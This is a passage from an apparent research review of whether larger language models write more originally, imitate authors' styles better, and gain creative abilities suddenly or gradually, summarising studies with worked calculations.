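Li and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly improve quality while novelty stays fairly stable. The Llama results fit this conclusion well, but with Qwen, novelty of wording fell by 7% and novelty of meaning rose by 17%. Both families cover only a twofold or threefold range of sizes, and GPT-4o judged its own stories as well as the other models'.

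The writing procedure had a larger effect on novelty. Novelty of meaning was 0.345 when the 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote alone and 0.441 when it used peer review. With peer review, the 1-billion-parameter Llama beat the larger one writing alone on every measure of quality and novelty, but peer review takes about nine times as much computation as writing a single story.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, avoided questions of taste by inventing an artificial task. They built a network of concepts joined by labelled links and trained models on the individual links. The models then had to find a route between two concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. A route's novelty is

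N = a × h + b × S

where h is the number of links, S is the average negative logarithm of the labels' frequencies, and a and b are weights. If both weights are 1, a route of three links whose labels have frequencies of 10%, 5% and 2% scores 3 + 3.07, or 6.07. The creativity score multiplies novelty by usefulness, which is zero if the route breaks any rule and otherwise increases with the number of rules.

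Creativity rose with both parameters and training compute in models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. But adding rules made the models' routes less novel, and this trade-off was no better in the larger models. Schapiro and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they say it casts doubt on language models' long-term creative potential. Their largest model had one seven-hundredth of Chinchilla's parameters. Rules also leave fewer possible routes for any solver, so the task itself may cause part of the decline in novelty. Comparing the models' routes with the best possible ones would show how much the models could still improve.

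A trade-off can also persist while both qualities improve. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) examined the best combinations of originality and quality that the OLMo and Pythia models achieved on three creative tasks. Larger models achieved better combinations, and so did post-trained ones. The paper counted output as original if it didn't reproduce the training data, so this result need not contradict the evidence that post-training reduces originality. A model that writes the same new story for everyone would do well on that measure and badly on NoveltyBench.

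More recent evidence is mixed. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro improved at combining ideas from different areas but got slightly worse at exploring unusual solutions. It attributes this to scale, which it says helps models find connections but also strengthens their tendency to choose routine answers. That is plausible, but Google may have changed much more than the model's scale.

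### Have creativity scores stopped rising?

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task and the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months, and GPT-4 scored lower than in earlier studies. Every model beat the average human at finding alternative uses, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

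The models had good average scores but very few outstanding answers, which suggests that their scores were tightly bunched. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, a model whose average is 0.3 human standard deviations above the human average, and whose share of outstanding answers is 0.28%, has about a third of the human spread. Doubling that spread would raise the share to about 8%, while doubling the model's lead over the human average would raise it to only about 3%. Someone who can pick the best of many answers would therefore gain more from variety than from a better average.

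The lack of improvement is weak evidence of a limit on scaling. Haase and colleagues tested models in early 2025 that differed in much more than size. The same model, given the same prompt, could produce anything from a below-average answer to an original one, so differences from earlier studies may partly be luck. The tests also cover only part of creativity. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which scores on such tests had an average correlation of just 0.27 with other measures related to creativity.

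### Do readers want more originality?

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared 60 models with 60 people, one of whom they later excluded. Each wrote stories of up to five sentences that had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The human stories scored higher for novelty, surprise and variety. The models used longer and more complex sentences. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while the most repeated five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

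The automatic scores are crude. The novelty score starts from how far apart in meaning a story's main words are. It then measures how much that distance differs from the average in either direction, so a story whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel. The surprise score measures how much the distance changes from one sentence to the next, so it could miss a twist told in ordinary language.

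Human judges disagreed about which stories were more creative. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience gave the human stories an average of 3.58 out of 5 and the models' stories 2.33. Ordinary readers gave the human stories 2.45 and the models' stories 3.65. Their ratings rose with the number of different words in a story and fell as it became more novel or less like the other stories. These associations may partly reflect a general preference for the models' stories, which used more words and resembled each other more. The graduate students also identified the author correctly 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing could have affected their scores.

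The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the study doesn't break down the results by size, so it can't show whether scale narrows the gap. It suggests that a model could become more original yet lose votes from ordinary readers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a similar tension in suggested uses for objects. Raters tended to find the more original uses less useful, with a correlation of −0.49.

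More surprising prose isn't necessarily much better either. Sui compared how surprising sentences were with their quality scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences. The average correlations were 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for model writing, so surprise accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in the scores. For the human sentences in the *New Yorker* stories, the correlation was 0.02. Sui suggests these stories may already be close to the best level of surprise.

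### Is low originality a limit on scaling?

The evidence doesn't establish a limit on scaling that would keep larger models unoriginal however companies train and use them, because post-training has a large effect and differs between models. In Sui's study, instruction tuning left the ratio almost unchanged for Llama 3.1 8B (2.17 before and 2.13 after) and Mistral Small (2.13 and 2.08), but nearly doubled it for the smallest Gemma. Making a model follow instructions therefore doesn't have to make its output less surprising. NoveltyBench tested only models that had already had post-training, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of the post-training each size received.

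The flat results for base models are harder to dismiss, but they cover a narrow range of sizes and rely on each model scoring its own writing. A better test would give base models of several sizes identical post-training and have people read their stories. Raising the temperature wouldn't settle the question. When Sui raised it to 1.5, the writing of three of the four models was still far more predictable to the model that produced it than the human authors' writing was, and the fourth model became incoherent.

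A reader who sees only one story from each model can't tell whether a model gives everyone else the same plot, so an Elo rating based on such comparisons could keep rising while variety falls. A forecaster who cares about variety needs to predict it separately, perhaps using a test in which readers choose between sets of ten stories, one set from each model.

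## Does scale improve imitation of an author's style?

Pastiche is easier to check than most creative writing because it has a partial ground truth. For example, a computer can measure how closely an imitation of Jane Austen resembles her novels. Forensic linguists use such tests to help work out who wrote a disputed letter or text message, and researchers now also use them to measure how faithful a pastiche is to an author's style.

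### How the tests work

An authorship-verification model estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. A related test, authorship attribution, picks the most likely author from a list. Many verification models turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects style more than meaning. They then measure the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

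Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, built a test of this kind from Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. With the best of six embedding models, the average distance between two reviews was 0.197 when the same person wrote both and 0.371 when different people did. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair 96% of the time. A threshold of about 0.265 best separated the two groups, so a new text passes as the author's own if its distance from the author's real reviews is below that.

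An embedding model usually needs special training to recognize an author's style well. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) started with a general-purpose model that gave passages by the same novelist an average similarity of 0.72 and passages by different novelists 0.66. They trained it to score different books by one author as similar and books by different authors as dissimilar, which changed the averages to 0.68 for the same novelist and 0.27 for different novelists. Each pair came from a single genre, so the model couldn't succeed just by telling adventure stories from historical fiction.

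Even so, style is hard to separate from subject matter. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe an author's writing as a mixture, which in simplified form is

P(t) = Σ C(c) × S(t | c)

P(t) is the probability that the author writes text t, C(c) is how often the author writes about content c, and S(t | c) is the probability that the author would express that content as t. The sum runs over everything the author might write about. Style is S alone, but the test uses only the finished text, which depends on both C and S. A model may therefore recognise a food blogger by the recipes, and an imitator can score well by choosing the author's favourite subjects or copying the author's sentences.

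Copying had a large effect in Gupta and Ishihara's main experiment, which tested six models current in January 2026. Each model received three reviews, totaling about 2,100 words, by one of 100 people who each wrote in a consistent style. It then wrote a new review of a different kind of product. The team used a simple prompt and a detailed one, which included advice about style and an instruction not to copy.

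| Model | Reviews that passed as the author's | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |

People repeat themselves too, but only 58 sentences appeared in both halves of the sample of the reviewers' own texts. Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer had written about how hard it would be to convince Fitbit to implement something, and Gemini replaced the company's name with "the developers". Gupta and Ishihara concluded that Gemini's lead came largely from reusing text, and that Claude's much lower score was more consistent with real imitation.

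*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) cites research showing that larger models memorise more of their training text. A larger model could therefore score higher on imitations of a famous novelist because it has memorised more of the novels, so anyone plotting fidelity against scale needs to check each model's imitations for copied text.

### Fifty authors and two kinds of reader

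The most informative study of literary imitation, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used human readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate.

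For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They excluded the test passages from this training.

The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw a real passage by the imitated author and chose the excerpt closer to it.

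The team reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. Because readers have only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 2.9 times as often as the human one, a win rate of 74%. The table converts all the results this way.

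| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Win rate | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to the human ones. Their preference for the fine-tuned model was much clearer for style than for quality, where the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers already thought the prompted models wrote better than the human writers, and fine-tuning increased that preference. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles* describes an earlier version of the study with 131 general readers, so some published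 figures differ from these.

For the prompted excerpts, a quality forecast fitted to one group of readers would have wrongly predicted which side the other group preferred. General readers also disagreed among themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers, so two general readers picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. For fine-tuned excerpts, kappa was 0.67 for experts and 0.12 for general readers.

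Random clicking probably doesn't explain the general readers' results. The team required written reasons and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. General readers also chose the fine-tuned model for style 80% of the time, which random clicking couldn't produce. They seem to have had a real preference on average but to have agreed little about particular pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

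The experts seem to have changed their minds partly because fine-tuning removed the usual chatbot voice. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the effect of clichés was close to zero. Chatbot post-training may therefore have kept GPT-4o from writing literary prose as well as it could.

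The comparison favours the fine-tuned model in some ways. It trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included only 20 passages. The team generated a new excerpt if the first one copied the author or left out required content, and then had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical inconsistencies. The fine-tuning results in the table include any improvement from that editing. The excerpts are also short, so the results don't show whether the model could sustain a style through a whole novel.

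### Does more of the author's writing help?

The team found almost no relationship between the size of an author's body of work and how often readers preferred the fine-tuned model. The training data included two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. How much fine-tuning increased readers' preference over prompting was also unrelated to the amount of text, with a correlation below 0.1.

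This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each point on the graph pools all readers, and seven-eighths of the judgements came from general readers, who agreed with one another so little that a modest trend would be hard to detect. The models for Murakami, Atwood, Rushdie and Kazuo Ishiguro were also trained for one pass over their text and the others for three, which partly evened out the amount of training. Each author's result depends on a single AI excerpt.

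More text does seem to help when there is very little of it. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on between 5% and 100% of an 80,000-token sample from each author. Larger samples gave a better match to the author's linguistic habits. Eighty thousand tokens is roughly one book, so the two results are compatible. Most of the benefit may come from the first book or so, with little more from later books.

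### Do larger or newer models imitate better?

Chakrabarty and colleagues couldn't test the effect of model size. The three companies hadn't published their models' sizes, and GPT-4o was the only one of the three that outsiders could fine-tune through its API. The team also tried Llama 3.1, which comes in several known sizes, but dropped it because it followed the long instructions poorly. The study therefore can't show whether a smaller model would have gained as much from fine-tuning, or whether a larger one would have needed it less.

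Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) examine size more closely in *Catch Me If You Can?*, though only for prompted models and without human readers. They gave each of six models five samples by one of 400 everyday authors and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked it to write that text in the person's style. Verification models then compared the results with the original texts. On human writing, they were right 88% to 91% of the time. The table shows how often imitations by GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, passed.

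| Type of writing | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | GPT-4o mini, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% | 18% |

The high scores for news and emails are weak evidence of imitation, since GPT-4o did nearly as well without seeing any of the author's writing. The summary gave it the right content, which was apparently enough to pass verification. GPTZero, an AI detector, classed fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4o's news articles as human, even though 95% of them had passed verification. On blogs, which are a harder test, samples of the author's writing more than doubled the pass rate.

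Model size made much less difference. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by at most about three percentage points and did slightly worse on emails. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on blogs (21% against 17%) but worse on forum posts (50% against 56%). Providing ten samples instead of two also made little difference.

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, similarly found that the type of prompt affected fidelity more than model size did, across five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families. Showing a model several samples made it match the author's style up to 23.5 times as often as showing it none, and having it complete a text raised the match rate to 99.9%. Even the texts that matched the author's style were much more predictable than the human essays, with an average perplexity of 15.2 against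 29.5.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that established verification methods still worked against prompted imitations, and that changing the prompt made little difference. GPT-5.2 scored zero in Gupta and Ishihara's test, while GPT-4o passed 19% of the time on blogs in Wang and colleagues' test. These scores don't show that GPT-5.2 is worse, because Gupta and Ishihara required a new topic, while Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with a text that had the same content.

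In Gupta and Ishihara's test, reviews by GPT-5.2 Pro were no closer to the author's real ones than reviews by the less expensive GPT-5.2. The average distance over the two prompts was 0.458 for Pro and 0.449 for GPT-5.2. The paper gives an overall figure of 0.435 for Pro, which doesn't match its own results for the two prompts. Both averages are greater than the average distance between two different people's reviews.

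These tests measure what ordinary prompting achieves, not the most a model can do. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment in which more deliberate attacks with open models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time.

### When the method matters more than the model

Converting Chakrabarty and colleagues' results to Elo allows a comparison between the effects of fine-tuning and size. Among experts, the AI's rating relative to the human writers was about 340 points higher for style and 230 points higher for quality when it was fine-tuned rather than prompted. Among general readers, it was about 240 and 95 points higher. In several earlier experiments, Elo rose by 50 to 60 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, matching the quality improvement through size alone would take roughly 50 times as many parameters for general readers and over 10,000 times as many for experts.

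These multiples are only a rough guide, because the older experiments involved other tasks and readers. The prompted results also average three models over 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. But the gap is large enough that a forecaster should consider whether the model will be prompted or fine-tuned before considering its size. Someone who had fitted a curve to prompted models would have badly underestimated how favorably experts would judge a fine-tuned GPT-4o, even with a perfect forecast of the next model's size.

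Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Companies may limit its use by not offering it for their best models or by not allowing people to use it on a living author's books, and a scaling law can't predict either decision.

Scale may still matter, because fine-tuning plausibly works only on a sufficiently capable base model. A few books can teach a model an author's habits, but they are far too little text to teach it English or how a conversation between two characters usually goes. The model has to have learned those things already, and even the fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes made grammatical mistakes. If fine-tuning does depend on the base model in this way, a small model might gain almost nothing from training that greatly improves a large one, so the effects of size and fine-tuning can't simply be added together.

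Small models seem large enough when the only goal is to match an author's style. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain, then compared it with larger models that they only prompted. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the four authors.

| Model | Parameters | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 8 billion | 0.89 |
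| Gemma 3, prompted | 27 billion | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 32 billion | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 70 billion | 0.35 |
| GPT-oss, prompted | 120 billion | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned model had a large advantage because the program that scored it had also supplied the main reward during its training. The model may have learned what that program rewards in addition to how Austen writes. Comparing the prompted models with one another is fairer, and three of them scored almost the same despite their different sizes. GPT-oss scored higher, but the scoring program was trained partly on passages rewritten by a smaller GPT-oss model, which may have helped GPT-oss.

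Other studies of small models had similar results. Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated Dutch literature, and an automatic judge found that the models' writing became more similar to the originals in style, plot and character. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-Neo, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4o, on classic novelists. An informal expert check found recognisable traits in the model's sentences, but some were as simple as period words like "courage" in imitations of Louisa May Alcott.

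None of this shows that readers would enjoy a small model's pastiche. Fine-tuning doesn't always improve even fidelity by much. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) adapted models to single books. Human ratings rose from 42.5 with example prompts to 49.5 with fine-tuning for Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and from 54.5 to 57.2 for *1984*.

A reasonable working assumption is that fidelity depends mainly on the training method, while quality depends on both the method and the base model. To test this, researchers could fine-tune several sizes of one open model family on the same authors' books, then have experts compare the output of the fine-tuned and prompted versions with human imitations. If fine-tuning helped about equally at every size, a forecaster could add its benefit to an ordinary scaling curve. If the benefit appeared only in larger models, forecasters could not predict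 it from the results of small ones. If it shrank as models grew, prompting alone might eventually be enough.

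## Do creative abilities appear suddenly or gradually?

A forecast fitted to small models assumes that larger ones will stay on the same curve. The forecast fails if every small model lacks an ability and a larger one suddenly has it. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often that happens. Most of their evidence comes from arithmetic and exam questions, but the dispute matters for fiction too. A model whose prose improves gradually can still go quite quickly from almost never writing a publishable story to usually writing one.

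### The case for sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows.
2. On some tasks, scores stay near the level of guessing while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise far above it.
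3. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted more guessing.
4. Larger models may therefore gain abilities that nobody can predict by extrapolating from smaller ones.

Addition is the best-known example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

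Another example shows that flat performance across model sizes can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance.

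Wei and colleagues also sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, by how scores changed with scale. These are some of the tasks closest to creative writing.

| How scores changed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | Understanding abstract narratives, rephrasing |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA | Identifying irony, detecting figures of speech |
| Jumped with PaLM | Understanding metaphors, understanding fables |
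| Stayed at chance | Verifying authorship, telling real text from fake |
| Beat chance, but with no link to scale | Detecting dark humour |

Literary tasks appear in every row, so a forecaster can't assume they behave alike. The tasks also test whether a model can recognise irony or metaphor, which is different from using them well in its own writing.

### Could the scoring cause the jump?

Two years before the work on pass-at-k, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers:

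1. As a model grows, its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly.
2. Many tests give credit only if every token is right, or only if the model ranks the right option first.
3. Scoring of this kind can turn a smooth rise into a sharp one.
4. A short test can't detect a success rate of one in a thousand, so weak models seem to have no ability at all.
5. A jump in the score is therefore not enough to show a jump in the model.

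Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a constant and α is negative. Its chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If a model has probability p of getting each token right and errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is p^L. The table uses invented constants (c is 1 billion and α is −0.5) and a five-digit answer with one token per digit.

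| Parameters | Each digit right | All five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 sums, the two smallest models would usually get no more than one right, and the ability to add would seem to appear at 10 billion parameters. Counting wrong digits instead would show steady progress from the smallest model onward.

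Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they trained small networks to reconstruct images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but they deliberately made the ability seem to appear suddenly by counting only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

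### Jumps that survive other scoring

Counting wrong digits isn't obviously a better test of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also note that the results with extra test questions are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring explanation. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy was still at chance, but they couldn't use this to predict where accuracy would jump. On three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, the jump appeared under every measure BIG-Bench offered, including some that give partial credit. This is weaker evidence against the scoring explanation than it seems, because partial-credit scores can also jump. BLEU, one of the measures, is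 based on runs of up to four words that match a reference, and an answer with no matching run of four can score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a slight rise in the error rate made BLEU fall sharply.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, all three sizes scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to improve. The probability they gave to the right option, a continuous measure, started rising at the same point. Three other tests had about the same threshold, while scores on eight easier ones improved smoothly from the start. The 2.2 figure applies only to this team's data and way of splitting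 text into tokens.

Some jumps have a known cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, however researchers score it. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and others mixed invented biographies into web text. Models learned almost none of the biographical facts until their size, or the share of biographies in the data, passed a threshold. The jump also appeared in the loss.

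Evidence from large collections of models suggests that abilities improve gradually instead. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed leaderboard results for thousands of models on twelve tests and found no sharp transitions. But if each family of models improves suddenly at a different size, pooling their results will make the improvement look gradual. The finding is therefore more useful for predicting how the average model will perform than how the next model in a particular family will.

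Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that researchers had created some sudden abilities by their choice of scoring, but not that sudden abilities are impossible. The later experiments support this limited claim. A forecaster should distrust a jump on an all-or-nothing test, but can't assume that a better measure will always remove it.

### Training the same model again

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in which both camps are partly right. Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 copies of each of several small models to add long numbers. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

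At many sizes, the copies trained with different seeds split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that couldn't. The share of successful copies rose gradually as the models grew, but a researcher with only one copy of each size might see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. The first successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers, though most copies didn't succeed until the models were larger.

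Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises in equal steps across five successive model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 57% probability of a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 41% probability that the skill will appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

The two groups remained when the team measured loss on the test instead of exact answers, so scoring alone can't explain them. They also appeared in a real language model. The team reset the final layers of the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of a version three times as large scored roughly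 at the level of guessing or better.

Resetting part of a trained model isn't the same as training a new one, and none of the tasks was creative. If the finding holds for writing, a forecaster should estimate the chance that the next training run produces a model with a given skill, rather than the exact size at which the skill appears. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so even if a forecast of 70% is correct, that model could still lack the skill.

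### How a gradual preference can produce a sudden victory

The dispute has mostly been about questions with right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds. But even if no individual's judgements have a threshold, the way people combine their votes can create one.

Suppose a model gains 100 Elo points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and raters compare its stories with the same human-written story. Its win rate rises from 36% to 50% to 64% over two tenfold increases. The table also shows how often it would win a majority vote among 101 raters.

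| Compute, relative to the level that ties with the human | One rater prefers the model | Majority prefers it, independent votes | Majority prefers it, slight agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 36% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 64% | 99.8% | 80% |

If the votes are independent, the model goes from almost certainly losing the vote to almost certainly winning it while its individual win rate rises by only 28 percentage points. Most of the change happens near a 50% win rate. Raising the win rate from 45% to 55% takes about five times the compute and raises the chance of winning the vote from 16% to 84%.

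Votes are independent if every rater reads a different story by the model. If all 101 read the same story, their votes are linked, because some of the model's stories are better than others. The last column is based on a level of agreement (a kappa of 0.1) close to what Chakrabarty and colleagues found among general readers of imitated prose. Even that little agreement makes the curve much less steep. If the raters agreed perfectly, the majority would vote the same way as any one of them, so the last column would match the single-rater figures of 36%, 50% and 64%.

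This calculation assumes that the Elo trend continues, which isn't certain given the flattening above 13 billion parameters in Anthropic's experiment. But it does show that a headline such as "AI now beats human writers" can appear suddenly even when the models improve gradually.

### When one bad paragraph ruins a story

A story can also have a built-in threshold. Suppose a story has 20 paragraphs and fails if any of them fails, perhaps because a dead character speaks or the detective forgets a clue. If the paragraphs succeed or fail independently, the chance that the story succeeds is the chance that a single paragraph succeeds, raised to the power 20.

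| Good paragraphs | Clean stories | Stories with at most two bad paragraphs | At least one clean story in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% | 73% |
| 98% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The share of good paragraphs rises by less than a quarter, while the share of clean stories rises almost sixtyfold. The math is the same as for the five-digit sum, but the answer is longer.

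Real errors are probably less independent than this. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a model's errors are correlated and depend on a small share of tokens. It cites a measurement in which 9% of the tokens in ordinary text counted as key. Perplexity on those tokens closely tracked models' task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% was almost unrelated to it.

Stories may work similarly, because a model that loses track of the plot is likely to spoil several paragraphs at once. If each failed story contains five bad paragraphs on average, the share of clean stories rises from 20% to 60% to 92% across the table's three rows. This improvement is large but gradual. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster, as well as how many there are, to predict how suddenly complete stories will improve.

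### Which curve should a forecaster use?

Someone who reads one story by a model each night will notice a gradual change, because the win rate describes that experience fairly well. The change is most abrupt for an app that publishes children's stories without human review, because each story must be clean on the first attempt. A magazine can make the change more gradual by paying an editor to repair two paragraphs, or by generating ten stories and keeping one, so it could profit from a model that is useless to the app.

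One objection to gradual measures is that people care about thresholds. A mystery whose solution makes no sense has failed, even if 19 of its 20 paragraphs are excellent. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection for a word-unscrambling task, where the number of wrong tokens was only weakly related to whether the whole answer was right, which is probably what people want to know. The paper also concludes that even a precise forecast of another gradual measure would be too noisy to convert back into useful predictions of right answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about mastery of the task, not just the shape of a curve.

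The objection is right about what matters, but a forecaster can still predict thresholds by predicting the gradual quantity first and then converting it, as in the tables above. The conversion widens the range of uncertainty. If the forecast for good paragraphs is 90%, give or take three percentage points, the forecast for clean stories runs from 6% to 23%. An honest forecast near a threshold will often have to be that vague, but it is still more useful than assuming that a series of zero scores will continue.

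Audiences also respond less abruptly than individual readers. One reader gives up at the first cliché, while another forgives anything but a bad ending. If each reader has a personal minimum standard, the share who are satisfied can rise gradually as the writing improves, even though each reader switches from no to yes at a definite point. A publisher's sales would then change more gradually than any one subscriber's opinion.

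### What the evidence from creative work shows

The most direct test comes from expressive speech. In *BASE TTS*, Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) trained Amazon's text-to-speech model of the same name in three sizes to see whether it would gain abilities suddenly. They wrote 20 difficult sentences in each of seven categories, such as emotions, foreign words and questions. In one sentence, a character whispers so as not to wake a baby. An expert linguist rated each reading from 1 to 3, and ordinary listeners scored naturalness from 0 to 100 for two voices.

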